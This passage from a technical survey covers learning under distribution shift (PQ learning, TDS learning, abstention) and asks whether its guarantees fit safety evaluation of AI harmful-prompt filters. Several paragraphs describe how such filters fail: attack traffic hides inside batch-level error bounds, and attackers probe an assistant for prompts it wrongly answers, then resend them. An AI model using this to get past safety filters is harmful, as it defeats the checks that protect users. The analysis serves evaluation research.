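The search in step 2 can take too long even for simple classes, because it must find the best classifier for labels that may not fit any rule in C. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced it with an easier problem. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by whether h labels them 0 or 1. Within each group, it trains classifiers to pick out inputs that clearly come from Q and almost never any from P. It abstains on every input they pick out.

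Splitting the inputs by h's label is necessary. Suppose the rules are lines through the origin, the labelled inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the batch also contains v and −v. Every line through the origin puts v and −v on opposite sides, so no line separates v and −v from u and −u. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two points.

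Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning, a kind of learning with one-sided errors. PQ learning is therefore probably easier than learning with arbitrary label noise but harder than ordinary learning. An efficient method for PQ learning even simple rules of the form "all of these conditions hold" would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

Researchers have since obtained faster algorithms by assuming that P has a convenient mathematical form. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) covers the cases where P is Gaussian or uniform over bit strings. Its method searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the batch than under P, then abstains on the inputs where the square is largest, because most of them did not come from P. When a rule in the class fits the labels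 exactly, the guarantees also hold against an adversary who replaces any number of test inputs.

For linear rules that fit exactly, the running time is the number of input features raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). With arbitrary label noise, the exponent grows roughly like 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for an ε of 10%, before constants. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) covers richer classes of rules by comparing the batch with P separately for inputs that the classifier labels 0 and inputs it labels 1. For rules that combine s lists of conditions with "or", it reduces the exponent from roughly √s to log² s. These theoretical improvements are large, but they still require P to have a known, simple form.

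### Rejecting the whole batch

In 2024, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a coarser form of abstention called testable learning with distribution shift (TDS). The algorithm either rejects the whole unlabelled batch or returns a classifier with error at most ε on Q, and it must accept when P and Q are identical. The error bound holds as long as the true rule belongs to the assumed class. The absence of an alarm on unlabelled inputs provides no such bound. An evaluator could use the same approach and decline to publish a failure rate for a month of unusual traffic.

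A PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner by rejecting the batch whenever it would abstain on too many inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved the converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. If a TDS learner rejects a batch of m inputs, it has in effect distinguished Q from P. Replacing inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time reveals a position where a single replacement changes the decision more often than chance. This gives a weak test of whether any single input came from P or Q.

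Combining many weak tests divides the inputs into regions. In some regions, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier. Others contain mostly inputs from Q, and the new learner abstains there. The remaining regions contain so few inputs from Q that errors there have little effect on the error rate over Q.

It follows that TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning when P can be any distribution. This rules out efficient algorithms even for linear rules, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. But Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for linear rules when the learner can get labels for inputs it chooses before seeing the batch. A developer can do something similar by writing test prompts and having people label the outputs, although those outputs are unlikely to follow a linear rule.

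The original TDS definition also allows an algorithm to reject after a tiny shift, and an algorithm that did so would be useless on real traffic. Goel and colleagues require acceptance whenever the total variation distance is at most a tolerance θ, but their error bound grows with θ. If θ is set to 1% because attackers send 1% of messages, the bound can hold even when every attack message succeeds.

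*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS beyond simple yes-or-no rules. It gives an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, under conditions on the labelled distribution. This result is still far from covering large language models, which have many layers and produce text instead of a single number.

### Whether the assumptions fit safety evaluation

The guarantees assume that the true rule comes from a known, simple class. For a linear rule on 4,096-dimensional text embeddings, the VC dimension is at most 4,097. Bringing ε* down to 5% would then take about 90 million labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. With 3,000 labels, ε* exceeds 100%. Even 90 million labels would be enough only if some linear rule on the embeddings perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

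A small misfit has a large effect. If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 1% of inputs under both P and Q, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that errors and abstentions are both below √(0.01/8), or 3.5%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the sharpest known upper bound on errors when abstentions under P may reach a share a:

err_Q ≤ λ_Q + (λ_P + opt)/a + ε.

Here λ_P and λ_Q are the error rates, under P and Q, of the rule with the lowest combined error, and opt is the lowest error rate that any rule achieves under P. If all three are 0.1% and a is 5%, the bound is 4.1% plus ε, which is far above the failure rates developers usually want to measure.

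The guarantees also require the same labelling rule to hold under P and Q. In the earlier example, staff trainers and fraudsters send the same request for a realistic bank email. Suppose the label depends on the sender's purpose, and the learner was trained on many harmless copies of the request. Abstention then does not help when fraudsters start sending it, because abstention protects against unfamiliar inputs and this text is already familiar.

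Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, separates the part of this problem that a learner can measure. For a classifier h that answers everything, let

M = the largest value, over all rules c in C, of Pr_Q(h(x) ≠ c(x)) − Err_P(c).

The learner can estimate M from labelled inputs under P and unlabelled inputs under Q, and can train h to make M small. The error of h on Q is at most M + λ, where λ = λ_P + λ_Q. This improves on earlier bounds, which also include the lowest error under P. But estimating λ still requires labels from Q. For the attackers in the three-group example, λ was about 56% with rules that use only the group, so the bound would be about 56% even if M were zero.

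Rejectron also has to see the whole batch before answering. An evaluator studying last month's logs can do that, but a chat assistant has to reply immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could run the method daily and send the flagged inputs for inspection. A developer could fix S using one day's traffic and apply it the next day. The guarantee for later inputs then holds only if they come from the same Q, and attackers who find out what the system declines have a reason to send different inputs.

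Even when every assumption holds, the bound limits errors only as a share of the whole batch. If attackers send 1% of five million messages and ε is 5%, the algorithm can answer all 50,000 attack messages wrongly without exceeding its limit of 250,000 errors. Running the method on a smaller batch of suspicious traffic would give a more useful limit, if the developer can identify that traffic.

### Reporting errors and abstentions together

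Evaluators can use one part of this theory without accepting its assumptions, which is its practice of measuring errors and abstentions together. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes the usual pair of measures as coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. They are related to the error rate in PQ learning by

err_Q = coverage × selective risk.

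Suppose a filter declines 2% of ordinary traffic and 95% of attack traffic, with these results:

| Measure | Ordinary traffic | Attack traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 2% | 95% |
| Errors among all inputs | 0.1% | 1% |
| Errors among answered inputs | 0.1% | 20% |

The 1% error rate on attack traffic is accurate, but readers also need the 20% figure to see how often the filter's answers are wrong. The 20% figure alone doesn't show how rarely the filter answers attackers. An evaluator can measure the abstention rate on all five million inputs without human labels, but measuring either error rate requires labels from the attack traffic or assumptions like those above.

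Abstention also has drawbacks. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system may abstain more often for some groups because the labelled data under-represents them, so an overall abstention rate can hide these differences. In tasks with many steps, stopping halfway may itself cause harm. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies systems that learn by imitating an expert, treats abstention as handing control back to the expert, so the expert has to be available to take over.

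A chat assistant's refusals can be counted as abstentions in such a report, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Rejectron chooses what to decline by comparing a whole batch with labelled data, whereas an assistant usually relies on the model that writes its answers to decide when to refuse, one conversation at a time. Attackers can therefore search for prompts that the model answers when it should refuse and send each one repeatedly, as the simulated attacker did with SelectiveNet.
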